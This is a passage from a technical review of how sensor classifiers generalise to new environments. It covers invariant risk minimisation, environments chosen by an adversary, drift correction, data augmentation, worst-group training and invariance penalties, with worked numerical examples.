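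In this model, invariant risk minimisation finds the right classifier if there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, and barring coincidences among the means, among the classifiers that meet the method's requirement, the one with the lowest training error also uses environmental features.

For example, suppose there are two environmental features with equal noise. For the positive class, their means are 2 and 1 in the first room and 1 and 2 in the second. For the negative class, the signs are reversed. Each feature is unstable, but their sum looks invariant because its mean for the positive class is 3 in both rooms. In a new room where the positive-class means are −1 and −1, the sum points to the wrong class. A third training room with positive-class means of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because no weighted sum of the two features has the same mean in all three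 rooms unless both weights are zero.

The 36-month gas recordings have 128 features but only ten batches, so the theorem would cover them only if at most nine independent features varied between batches. An earlier guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues was also pessimistic, because the number of environments it required grew in proportion to the number of parameters in the part of the model that extracts features. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only two environments when a problem has a single environmental feature.

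When the mixture is non-linear, having more training environments than features may still not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that uses the environmental features everywhere except near the training data. With 100 environmental features, it can match the ideal classifier on all but about one in 270,000 training samples, so the invariance penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the environmental features reverse strongly enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that such a classifier exists and that the penalty does not exclude it, but not that training would find it.

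### Environments chosen by an adversary

Engineers seldom choose their training environments at random. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, studied what is possible when an adversary may choose both the training environments and the new one. They were motivated by diagnostic tools that are trained at hospitals with plenty of data and used at remote clinics that have none.

No absolute guarantee is possible here, so they use a relative one. They assume that some classifier in the class has an error of at most $\alpha$ in each of the $k$ training environments. They then rule out every classifier whose error exceeds a somewhat higher limit $\beta$ in any of those environments. In any new environment, the learner must do about as well as the worst remaining classifier does there. In the alarm with two sensors, "trust sensor 1" and "trust sensor 2" both remain, and one of these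 rules is always wrong in the new room, so the guarantee permits an error of 100%. The guarantee is useful only if the training environments were varied enough to rule out the bad rules.

For a class with VC dimension $d$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of labelled samples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

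Precision is expensive. If $\alpha$ is 5%, lowering $\beta$ from 10% to 6% multiplies the requirement by 15.

Tolerating a few exceptions greatly reduces the requirement. If a surviving classifier may exceed the limit in a fraction $\gamma$ of the training environments, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$ in the formula. With 100 rooms and a tolerance of 10%, the requirement falls tenfold, and adding more rooms doesn't change it. However, the guarantee is weaker, because more classifiers survive and the worst of them may be worse.

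This also improves the earlier result for random environments. The 2025 algorithm needs accurate error estimates from every training environment, so its total number of labels grows with the number of environments. The newer method's total does not depend on the number of environments, although that number must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. In exchange, the classifier may fail in roughly an extra fraction $\gamma$ of new environments.

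Another of the theorems shows that, in the worst case, labels from the new environment do not reduce the number of training samples needed until there are enough labels to learn the task from that environment alone. That takes about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ labels for an excess error of $\varepsilon$, which is a modest number for simple classifiers. For example, a threshold on one sensor has a VC dimension $d$ of 1, so a technician can relearn it from relatively few labelled readings.

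### A small-sample guarantee that does not hold

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, answers yes, provided the learner uses strong regularisation. The setting has $E$ training environments with $N$ samples each, and the learner minimises its training error plus a penalty $\mu$ times the squared size of the classifier. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error in the new environments exceeds the training error by at most

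$$\left(\frac{2\sigma^2\kappa^2}{\mu EN}+\beta^*\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}}+2\sqrt{2}\,M\,\bar{D}.$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the loss can change, $\kappa$ limits the size of the inputs after a transformation, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. $\beta^*$ is the smallest change in training error, across all classifiers in the class, when one environment replaces another. $\bar{D}$ is the average distance between the training and new distributions.

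The first part of this formula depends on a false theorem earlier in the paper. That theorem is meant to limit the gap between training error and true error by how much the training error can change when one environment is replaced. Its proof multiplies the gap by the number of samples but does not multiply the change by the same number.

The theorem's bound fails for a classifier that is right half the time in every environment, given ten training environments with one sample each. Replacing one environment changes the training error by at most 0.1, so the theorem puts the true error within 0.04 of the training error with 95% confidence. But in 38% of cases the training error is 0.4 or lower, at least 0.1 below the true error of 0.5. Correcting the step widens the margin to 0.39.

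The distance term would be a problem even if the proof were correct. Training cannot reduce it, as Zheng acknowledges. The distance can be as large as 0.83, but once its average exceeds about 0.35, the bound no longer limits a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Regularisation may still help in practice, but this theorem is not evidence that it does.

### When the right answer depends on the environment

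All of these guarantees are weak or empty if no single classifier does well everywhere. Zhu and colleagues studied this case, which they call posterior drift, in October 2025. They assume that environments are drawn at random and that the classifier receives some information about its environment, both in training and in use. This information could be a description of the room or a batch of unlabelled readings from it.

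Their second theorem gives a lower bound on how much this information reduces the error rate. Suppose the best classifier with the information always gives its answer a probability at least $\gamma$ higher than the runner-up's. Suppose also that, for the same input, two random draws of the environment information lead it to different answers with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Then the best classifier without the information has an error rate at least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ higher. For example, if $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its error rate is at least 8 percentage points higher.

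The margin condition is hard to meet with sensor data. In the one-sensor example, a reading exactly at a room's threshold is equally likely to be A or B, so the margin there is zero and the theorem does not apply. The paper's more general bound, which weights each disagreement by its margin, still applies. The theorem also compares the best possible classifiers, while a real one has to learn from a limited number of environments how to use the information.

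Their experiments used language models and image models, which are much larger than the classifiers on sensors. When people disagreed about the sentiment of a sentence, adding the annotator's age, region and similar details raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. For product reviews by people who were not in the training data, adding 20 of the same person's other reviews raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. For images of objects in different styles, where one classifier suits every style, adding a description of the style raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and the gain mostly shrank with larger models.

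### Assumptions an engineer can check

| Assumption | Where it is needed | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The new inputs resemble the old ones | Ben-David and colleagues | Collect unlabelled readings in the new room and compare them |
| One classifier does well everywhere | All the guarantees above except that of Zhu and colleagues | Train one classifier on all the available rooms and look at its worst room |
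| Environments are independent random draws | Dwork, Hu and Shao; Zhu and colleagues | Choose the rooms by lottery from a list of likely sites |
| There are more environments than environmental features | Rosenfeld and colleagues | Count the features whose class means differ between rooms |

The first of these checks can be falsely reassuring, because a room with familiar inputs may still have different labels. The second can show that its assumption is false, but it can't confirm that the assumption holds in a room outside the data. Counting unstable features can also mislead, since a feature that was stable in all the training rooms may change in the next one.

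Random sampling is different because the engineer can make the assumption true. A company that plans to install detectors in 5,000 kitchens can draw 59 of them at random, test a finished classifier in each, and apply the calculation above, which does not require VC dimensions. The conclusion holds for those 5,000 kitchens at the time of the test, but does not extend to the same kitchens two years later, because the future state of an ageing sensor is not a random draw from its past states.

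## Does more varied training data help?

Training on more environments usually raises accuracy in a new one, provided they differ from each other in the same way that the new one differs from them. On the 36-month gas recordings, a long and varied training history raised one small classifier's accuracy by about 50 points, and labelled samples from the new period raised it by about 8 more. Adding data from an unsuitable source can lower accuracy.

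An engineer can enlarge a training set with more samples, more environments, or environments closer to the new one. To compare their effects in the one-sensor example, suppose the new room has an offset of +2.

| Offsets in the training rooms | Threshold learned | Accuracy in the new room |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with any number of samples | 1 | 51.1% |
| 0 and +1 | 1.5 | 57.9% |
| 0 and +4 | 1 or 5 | 51.1% |
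| +1.5 and +2.5 | 3 | 97.7% |

Training on the rooms at 0 and +4 does not help, even though the new room lies between them. Those two rooms are so far apart that no single threshold suits both, and the lowest pooled error comes from a threshold that fits one and not the other.

### More samples or more environments

A clean experiment would vary the number of training environments while keeping the total number of samples fixed, which experiments on sensors seldom do. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes such a design for rotated and coloured digits. The number of training environments $K$ goes from 3 to 17, and each contributes at most $1/K$ of a fixed total.

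Hoddes, Bijamov and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition*, came close. They trained networks to fill in missing stretches of motion signals from the phones of 60 people, about 1,600 hours in all. They then shrank the training set in two ways, either removing whole people or removing random samples while keeping everyone. In both cases the error on test data followed a curve

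$$L = aD^{-b},$$

where $D$ is the number of hours. The exponent $b$ was 0.044 to 0.052 when the extra hours came from extra people, and 0.015 to 0.020 when they came from the same people. Doubling the hours therefore cut the error by about 3% with new people and about 1% without. In one of the five test splits, the fitted curves give the same error for 100 hours spread over everyone as for about 560 hours from a subset of the people.

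These figures measure how well networks with 1 to 63 million parameters reconstruct a signal, so the ratio may differ for a small classifier. Hoddes and colleagues also note that results from a 2024 study by Narayanswamy and colleagues suggested instead collecting more hours of data, without necessarily more variety. That study used summary statistics for each minute instead of raw signals.

*AdaBrain-Bench* (2025), which also tested large pre-trained networks, measured accuracy directly on brain signals recorded through the scalp. Every pass over the training data used the same number of samples, however many people they came from. On one sleep dataset, balanced accuracy on new people was 40.7% after training on one person and about 23 points higher after training on 40. Adding more people beyond that made little difference.

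Other experiments increase the number of people or environments and the number of samples together. In *Human Activity Recognition Based on Electrocardiogram Data Only* (2025), the F1 score on unseen people rose from 0.09 with one training person per activity to 0.72 with 37, and was still rising at the last step, but the number of samples grew with the number of people. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of training environments for Wi-Fi gestures and kept 20 real samples per gesture in each, so their total also grew. Accuracy reached 82.5% with four environments. When they varied only the number of samples per gesture in each environment, from 4 to 20, accuracy also rose, reaching 84.6%. Both the number of environments and the number of samples mattered in that study, probably because 4 samples per gesture is very few.

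More varied training data clearly failed to help in only one case, which involved detecting ships with underwater microphones. In *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026) trained random forests to detect whether a ship was within 50 km, using five summary features of each recording. They trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training stations, roughly 4 to 16 stations, and tested on others. The AUC was 0.598, 0.614, 0.609 and 0.616, respectively. The uncertainty ranges all overlap, and the researchers call the test exploratory because the number of recordings also varied. More stations could hardly have raised the score much, given only five features and labels that record whether a ship was nearby, not whether it could be heard. Even a random split, where every station appears in training, gave an AUC of only 0.661.

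The effect is much larger for gas sensors. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, built a 6 kB network and tested it on the 36-month recordings. It averaged 38.7% on the nine later batches when trained only on the first batch, which has 445 samples, and 89.0% when trained on all the batches before the test batch. All three kinds of enlargement contribute to this difference, because the longer history has more samples, more periods and more recent periods.

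But the benefit of a longer history seems to level off. Warner and colleagues' network scored 86.9% when trained on all earlier batches, and Siwek and colleagues' classifiers scored 85% to 89% when trained on all nine other batches. Three quite different designs therefore scored about 10 points or more below what a classifier can reach within a batch.

These results favour spending a fixed budget on short recordings in many places rather than long ones in a few. Theory also supports this. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives that the number of samples needed per environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments.

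### Choosing sources that resemble the new environment

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, varied the source of added training data while keeping the amount fixed. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. A logistic regression trained only on one hospital's patients had an AUC of 0.842 at that hospital. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same amount of data from a mixture of all the other hospitals left it at 0.842.

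The researchers measured similarity by training a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart. For each of the candidate hospital's records, the classifier estimated the probability that it came from that hospital, and the score was the average of these probabilities. A score is near 0.5 when the records are hard to tell apart and near 1 when they are easy to tell apart. The score was about as useful without the outcome labels as with them, so an engineer could compute it from unlabelled readings in a new room. Comparing the hospitals' patients by age, race and sex did not predict which data would transfer.

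Extra samples reduce random error, but they also bias the classifier away from the test hospital's data if their source resembles that hospital less than the existing training set does. This harm is most likely when the home hospital already has enough data for a good model. The proposed remedy is to rank the candidate sources by the score and add the closest first.

The evidence for the ranking is weak. When the researchers trained on one hospital and tested on another, the score had a correlation of only −0.30 with the change in AUC, so it explains about 9% of the variation. Most of the hospitals had mortality of 5% to 10%, so an AUC from 400 patients depends on 20 to 40 deaths, and a change of 0.015 could easily be chance. For another hospital, a recurrent network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar sources. When the researchers added hospitals, the training set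 always included the test hospital's own patients, so those results show how much dissimilar data can reduce performance for a hospital that has its own records, not how well a model transfers to a hospital that has none.

### How combining datasets creates a shortcut

Adding data can also do harm by making a sample's source predictive of its label. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. For each of nine diagnostic labels and every ordered pair of datasets, they compared a large image network trained on one dataset with the same network trained on both. They tested each network on new X-rays from both datasets and recorded its lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease, from each dataset.

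Adding a second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), although the added data came from one of the two places where the network was tested. When the researchers kept the total number of images fixed, adding the second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings.

The cause is that pneumonia is more common in some datasets than in others. It occurs in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. Suppose an X-ray has signs that are 20 times as common with pneumonia as without it. Its probability of showing pneumonia is then 59% in the first dataset and 21% in the second. A network that can recognise the source will therefore predict "pneumonia" for one and "no pneumonia" for the other, on the same medical evidence. Recognising the source is easy, since a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of the image was enough to tell two of the datasets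 from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

This rule improves average accuracy as long as each hospital's rate of disease stays the same. But it misses more pneumonia patients at hospitals where the disease is rare, and it would miss many more if the rate there rose. In 37 of the 47 harmful settings, accuracy rose for the groups that the source predicts correctly and fell for the others, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

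Adding a dataset was more likely to worsen detection when the disease was less common in it than in the original dataset. This may also be more likely when the disease is hard to see. Added data usually worsened detection of pneumonia but almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, even though the rate of enlarged hearts also varied widely between datasets.

As a remedy, Compton and colleagues tried discarding healthy patients from the dataset with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. This raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where the added data had hurt, and in 33 of them the two datasets together did better than one alone. But discarding images also made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the added data had helped.

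Sensor datasets can have the same flaw in a more extreme form. *Evaluation of Low-Frequency Restriction, Pitch-Shift Augmentation, and Average Pooling*, by Kawamura, Sera and Ono, used sound recordings from eight Chinese cities to train a network to identify eight kinds of place. Six of the eight kinds, including restaurants and airports, were recorded in only two cities each. The researchers trained the network on half the cities and tested it on the other half, so the training recordings for each of those six kinds came from a single city. The network scored 95.8% on new recordings from the same cities and 41.6% on recordings from the others. For restaurants in an unfamiliar city, no version of the network exceeded 3.5%, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. With this data, the network could have learned to recognise the city instead of the place, though the researchers did not test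 whether it did.

The problem is easiest to fix before data collection starts. If every class occurs in every environment in the same proportion, the environment alone gives no information about the label. Dennler and colleagues gave similar advice for gas classification after finding that a classifier could identify a gas before its release.

### Variation made in software

When recording in more places is impractical, engineers alter the recordings they have, a practice called data augmentation. Each time a sample comes up in training, the program applies a random change to it and keeps the label. Augmentation prepares a classifier for a new environment only if the environment makes the same kind of change and the label remains correct. Zheng points out in the paper on small samples that augmentation adds no independent samples.

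**Offsets.** The program adds a random constant to the training readings. With one sensor this doesn't help, because offsets that are equally often positive and negative leave the best threshold at 1. It can help if there is also a reference sensor that has the same offset and amount of noise as the main sensor but does not respond to the classes. Ordinary training in one room produces a rule that does not use the reference sensor. If the program adds the same wide-ranging random offset to both sensors, the best rule uses the difference between their readings. This rule scores 92.1% in every room if both sensors shift together, while the original rule scores 97.7% in the first room and 51.1% in the room at +2. If only the main sensor shifts by +2, the difference rule scores 53.9%.

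**Gains.** Multiplying all the channels in a training sample by one random factor, or gain, prepares a classifier for a sensor array that loses sensitivity evenly. The classifier learns to use the ratios between channels and loses most of the information in the overall signal strength, such as the concentration of a gas. It is no better prepared for sensors that age at different rates. Kim and colleagues removed the common gain directly by scaling every sample vector to the same length.

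A motion sensor reports acceleration along three axes. Multiplying each reading by a random rotation matrix imitates a watch or phone worn at another angle, but not a move from the wrist to the pocket, where the movement is different. Large rotations can also make the label wrong. A phone at rest measures gravity as (0, 0, 1) when flat and (1, 0, 0) when on its side. If the angle distinguishes lying from standing, unrestricted rotation erases the difference, because both vectors have length 1 and can be rotated into each other.

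Adding noise, an independent random number, to every training reading prepares a classifier for a noisier sensor. It also spreads the weight across duplicate sensors. In the earlier example with two identical sensors, adding noise to both makes equal weights the best choice, so accuracy is 75.0% after one sensor shifts. Without noise, accuracy could be higher or lower, depending on chance. Noise does not help when both sensors shift by the same amount.

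**Mixed signal statistics.** The program takes a recording with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and gives it values part of the way towards those of a recording from another environment:

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu_{\text{mix}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\mu',$$

where $\mu'$ is the other recording's mean, $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ follows the same rule. If one recording has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the other has 14 and 4, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the new values are 12 and 3. A reading of 13 becomes 16.5. This prepares a classifier for rooms whose level and spread fall between those of the training rooms. It does not extend beyond their range or change the shape of a signal, and it discards useful information where the level depends on the class.

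A **randomised simulator** generates recordings from a physical model and draws the unknown quantities at random. For the Wi-Fi gesture in the earlier calculation, the unknown is the phase of the fixed reflections. Recordings with the same label would show the amplitude falling in some simulated rooms and rising in others, so a classifier could learn to look for a change in either direction. A simulator cannot cover effects that its model leaves out, such as a second person in the room. It can also reveal a limit of the sensor. In a room where the phase goes from 45 degrees before alignment to 45 degrees after it, the amplitude is 1.15 at both ends of the gesture, so a classifier that compares only the two ends cannot detect the gesture.

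Published gains from augmentation vary a great deal. Kawamura and colleagues shifted the pitch of their training recordings, trying eight combinations of how far and how often to shift it. Accuracy in unfamiliar cities was 40.2% to 42.6%, against 41.6% without the shifts, and five of the eight combinations lowered it. The cities apparently did not differ in pitch. Keeping only the lowest 24 of 64 frequency bands worked better, raising accuracy to 46.9% in unfamiliar cities, though accuracy in familiar ones fell from 95.8% to 90.8%. The researchers chose the number of bands using the test cities, which inflates the result, but the system also came second in a contest with fresh recordings, where the pitch-shifting system came fourth.

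Hoddes and colleagues had more success with motion data. Transforming the signals during pre-training improved their best scores at every network size, but larger networks gained more, so a small classifier may benefit less. Lu and colleagues' HAROOD benchmark compared 16 methods for activity recognition, including Mixup, which blends pairs of samples and their labels. None was consistently the best.

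### What a little data from the new environment is worth

Labelled samples from the new environment are the most direct remedy, and a few can improve accuracy considerably if the classifier starts from good features. In *TransfHAR* (2026), participants each chose seven activities for a wrist sensor to recognise. A network pre-trained on other data turned the signals into features, and a simple classifier learned the activities from each person's own examples. One labelled window of 2.56 seconds per activity, 18 seconds in all, gave a balanced accuracy of 75.2%. One minute per activity gave 90.4%. The standard deviation between people was 15.6 points with a single window and 4.8 with a minute, so the longer recording mainly protects against a bad example. Because people defined their own activities, there is no baseline score without their data.

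Recalibrating a gas sensor also takes far less data than calibrating it from scratch. In *Interpretable Calibration Transfer and Drift Compensation for MOS Gas Sensors*, Schauer, Morsch and colleagues (2026) estimated the concentrations of acetone and toluene in gas mixtures. Their seven sensors came from two production batches and spent a year in the field between two calibrations. Retraining the last stages of the old model on a tenth of the new calibration data cut its error by up to 93%, to between 18 and 28 parts per billion. This is a regression task, so the reduction in error does not convert into points of accuracy.

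Kim and colleagues give the most useful comparison, because they tested the same small network with and without labelled samples from the new batch. These samples made up 20% of the batch, about 300 on average.

| Starting point | No adaptation | Unlabelled samples | Labelled samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first batch only | 38.7% | 37.5% | 47.9% |
| Kim and colleagues, all earlier batches | 89.0% | 90.9% | 97.3% |
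| Liu, Wi-Fi on new hardware | 49.1% | not given | 81.5% |

The 90.9% comes from a different method, which aligns the old and new readings. Liu's labels came from a camera. The scores without adaptation also use some new data, because Kim and colleagues subtracted each batch's median from its readings before classifying them.

Labels added 8 to 9 points from either starting point, so they could not replace varied training data. The score of 47.9% is low, since classifiers trained within a batch come close to 100%. One likely reason is that half of the loss pulled the adapted network towards the outputs of the old one, which was wrong about most of the new batch. Another possible reason is that the test samples came from the end of each batch, while the labelled samples came from earlier in it. A rival method with the same labels scored only 49.5%, so the timing of the samples may matter as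 much as the training method.

The unlabelled version trained the new network on the old network's confident predictions. When most of those predictions are wrong, the new network only learns the same mistakes. In the one-sensor example, a second classifier trained on the first one's predictions in the room at +2 would learn the same wrong threshold.

Alignment transforms the new signals so that their statistics, such as the correlations between channels, match those of the training data, without using the classifier's answers. *A Unified SPD Token Transformer Framework for EEG Classification* (2026) reports accuracy from about 24% to 46.5% on unseen people in a four-class brain-signal task, depending on the person and the network. It cites earlier work that reached 50% to 60% or more with alignment, but comparing separate studies gives only a rough estimate of the gain.

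### Correcting drift one reading at a time

Self-labelling works better in small steps. Suppose the offset in the one-sensor example grows by 0.2 a week. At the end of each week, the device moves its threshold to the midpoint between the average of the readings it labelled A and the average of those it labelled B. Accuracy stays at about 96% while the offset climbs to +2, where a fixed threshold would score 51.1%. This works because each week's shift is small enough that the device still labels most readings correctly.

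Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, adapt after every reading, so their device never needs to store a batch of data. It converts each reading into pulses, with earlier pulses for stronger signals, and passes them through a network modelled on the brain's smell circuits. This network adjusts its connections according to the relative timing of the pulses, without labels, so that its response to a gas stays recognisable as the sensors drift. A second network then scores each gas. The device picks the gas with the highest score, and the connections that produced that score change to fit the new reading.

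The simulation had 36 sensors, five gases and 50 stages, with labels for only the first ten stages. The system kept the highest accuracy under gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and sudden change. It beat versions without the first network, including one with the same total number of neurons, and a version that did not learn during use. However, every simulated stage contained exactly one sample of each gas, which makes self-labelling much easier than in a room where one gas may be absent for months. On the 36-month recordings the system also beat older methods, but that comparison uses only the gas each method recognised best, so a gain in average accuracy is still unproven.

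A simpler correction, which needs no learning during use, is to subtract an earlier reading from each new one. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the year-long recordings of three substances, with the time lag tuned to the dataset. It raised the accuracy of a recurrent network from 43.4% to 52.7% and of a convolutional one from 59.2% to 62.6%, but lowered that of a plain network that ignores the order of readings from 56.3% to 53.4%. Their own network, which learns several lags in training and sees no data from the later period, did better than all three, at 70.6%.

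Unlike labelled calibration, automatic correction can hide a sensor fault or remove a real signal. *PEDOT:PSS for Printed Flexible Sensors*, a review of sensors made from a conducting polymer, says online methods suit drift that is smooth and mostly shared by the sensors. It cites one method that extended the useful life of a gas array by four to ten months. If a sensor cracks or an electrode loses contact, the same methods treat the fault as drift and return plausible but wrong values. Similarly, a detector that keeps subtracting its recent average would treat the rising signal from a slow gas leak as drift and cancel it. An occasional test with a known gas would expose either error.

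## Do regularisation and invariance penalties help?

Ordinary regularisation makes a classifier less sensitive to its particular training samples, but it does not remove a shortcut and can make one worse. Invariance penalties target shortcuts directly. They work in some examples designed for them, but in large comparisons they seldom beat well-tuned ERM by more than a few points. For small networks on body-worn sensors, the most consistent gains come from methods that match gradients between environments, which gained 2 to 11 points on one dataset.

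A simplified version of the coloured digits, from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, makes the methods easy to compare. The label, the shape and the colour are each +1 or −1. As before, shape matches the label 75% of the time, and colour matches it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments but 10% in the test environment. The classifier computes a score

$$f = a\,x_{\text{shape}} + b\,x_{\text{colour}}$$

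and answers with its sign. With squared loss, ERM finds $a = 0.29$ and $b = 0.60$. Since $b$ is larger, the answer always follows the colour, and accuracy in the test environment is 10%.

### Ordinary regularisation

**Weight decay** adds the squared size of the weights $\theta$ to the training loss:

$$R(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

A network usually needs large weights to bend its boundary sharply enough to fit one wrongly labelled sample among many correct ones. The penalty on large weights discourages this, so the network fits less of the label noise.

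In the two-feature example, weight decay shrinks both weights. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $a$ is 0.19 and $b$ is 0.32. But $b$ is larger than $a$ at every value of $\lambda$, so weight decay doesn't change any of the classifier's answers. It can also favour a shortcut. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the smallest weights that separated the animals included a nonzero weight on the background.

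**Dropout** sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$ at every training step and divides the remaining outputs by $1-p$, so the network cannot rely on one combination of units that happens to fit a few samples. After training, all units stay on. If dropout removes each of the two features half the time, the best weights are 0.19 and 0.32, the same as with weight decay.

Like added noise, both methods favour equal weights on two identical sensors, so the result no longer depends on the random starting weights.

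**Early stopping** keeps the weights from the point in training where the validation loss was lowest. Networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise individual samples, so stopping early avoids much of the memorising. But shortcuts are often broad patterns too. When the weight on a shortcut fades only slowly during training, as in the statistical skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described, stopping early leaves more of that weight in place.

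**Weight averaging** replaces the final weights with their average over the last $T$ steps:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t.$$

Random batches of data push the weights back and forth around a good solution, and averaging the weights over training steps cancels some of this noise. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) reports that one version, SWAD, has achieved some of the best results on the standard image benchmarks. But if the classifier relies on colour at every step, the averaged classifier will also rely on it.

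### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, changed the training objective as well as the regularisation. They divided the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected shortcut, and minimised the loss in the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

In the two-feature example, a rule that follows colour misclassifies every sample in the groups where colour and label disagree. A rule that follows shape has a 25% error rate in every group, so this objective favours shape.

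Their first dataset, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the second, networks had to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and blond men were rare. In the third, networks judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and they could use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

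| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Faces | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Faces | Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Faces | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

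With standard regularisation, these large networks classified almost every training sample correctly. The loss was close to zero in every group, so minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average made little difference. The networks failed only on new samples from the rare groups. Worst-group training still gained 17 points on Waterbirds, but nothing on faces and less than a point on sentence pairs.

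Strong regularisation, such as weight decay 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, stopped the networks from fitting every training example, and the objective determined where they made mistakes. ERM allowed errors in the rare group, so regularisation alone cut its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% or less. Worst-group training limited those errors but lowered average accuracy by about one to four points compared with standard ERM. Strong weight decay did not help on the sentence pairs, where only early stopping worked.

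Models also generalise worse on rare groups. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test samples than on training samples in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. If one group has a hundredth as many samples as another, the amount added to its loss is ten times as large.

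Strong regularisation stops a classifier from fitting all its training data, so worst-group training might work without extra regularisation for a small classifier that already cannot fit it all. Worst-group training also requires the engineer to know the shortcut and label it in every training sample, which is harder to satisfy. Without those labels, engineers usually treat each environment as a group, which is much weaker. In the two-feature example, the colour rule has an error of 20% in its worst training environment, against 25% for the shape rule, so training for the worst environment picks colour. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a classifier that minimises the worst environment's error also satisfies the conditions for minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, and in this example no such weighting favours shape.

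### Four invariance penalties

An invariance penalty keeps the average loss and adds a term for differences between environments. The four most common penalties each measure a different quantity.

**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** looks for a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. Finding one exactly requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues used a practical version:

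$$\sum_e \left[R^e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The number $w$ multiplies all the classifier's scores. If the derivative is zero in an environment, making the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss there.

**V-REx**, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises the variance of the losses. With $m$ environments and average loss $\bar R$, it minimises

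$$\bar R + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e \left(R^e - \bar R\right)^2.$$

**CORAL**, from Sun and Saenko (2016), compares the features in the network's last hidden layer. It penalises differences between environments in their means $\mu_e$ and covariance matrices $C_e$:

$$\bar R + \lambda\sum_{e<e'}\left(\|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2 + \|C_e-C_{e'}\|^2\right).$$

**Fishr**, by Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), compares gradients. For each training sample, it computes the direction in which that sample would change the final layer's weights. If $v_e$ lists the variances of these gradients in environment $e$ and $\bar v$ is the average of these lists, Fishr minimises

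$$\bar R + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e \|v_e-\bar v\|^2.$$

A related method, Fish, favours weights where the environments' average gradients point the same way, so that a step that reduces the loss in one environment also reduces it in the others.

The table applies the four penalties to the two-feature example. The colour rule gives scores of ±0.7 and the shape rule gives scores of ±0.5, which minimise squared loss when each feature is used alone.

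| Method | Quantity | Colour rule, two training environments | Shape rule, two training environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Derivative of the loss (should be zero) | −0.07 and +0.07 | 0 and 0 |
| V-REx | Loss, here as an error rate | 10% and 20% | 25% and 25% |
| CORAL | Mean and variance of the feature | 0 and 1 in both | 0 and 1 in both |
| Fishr | Variance of the gradients | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

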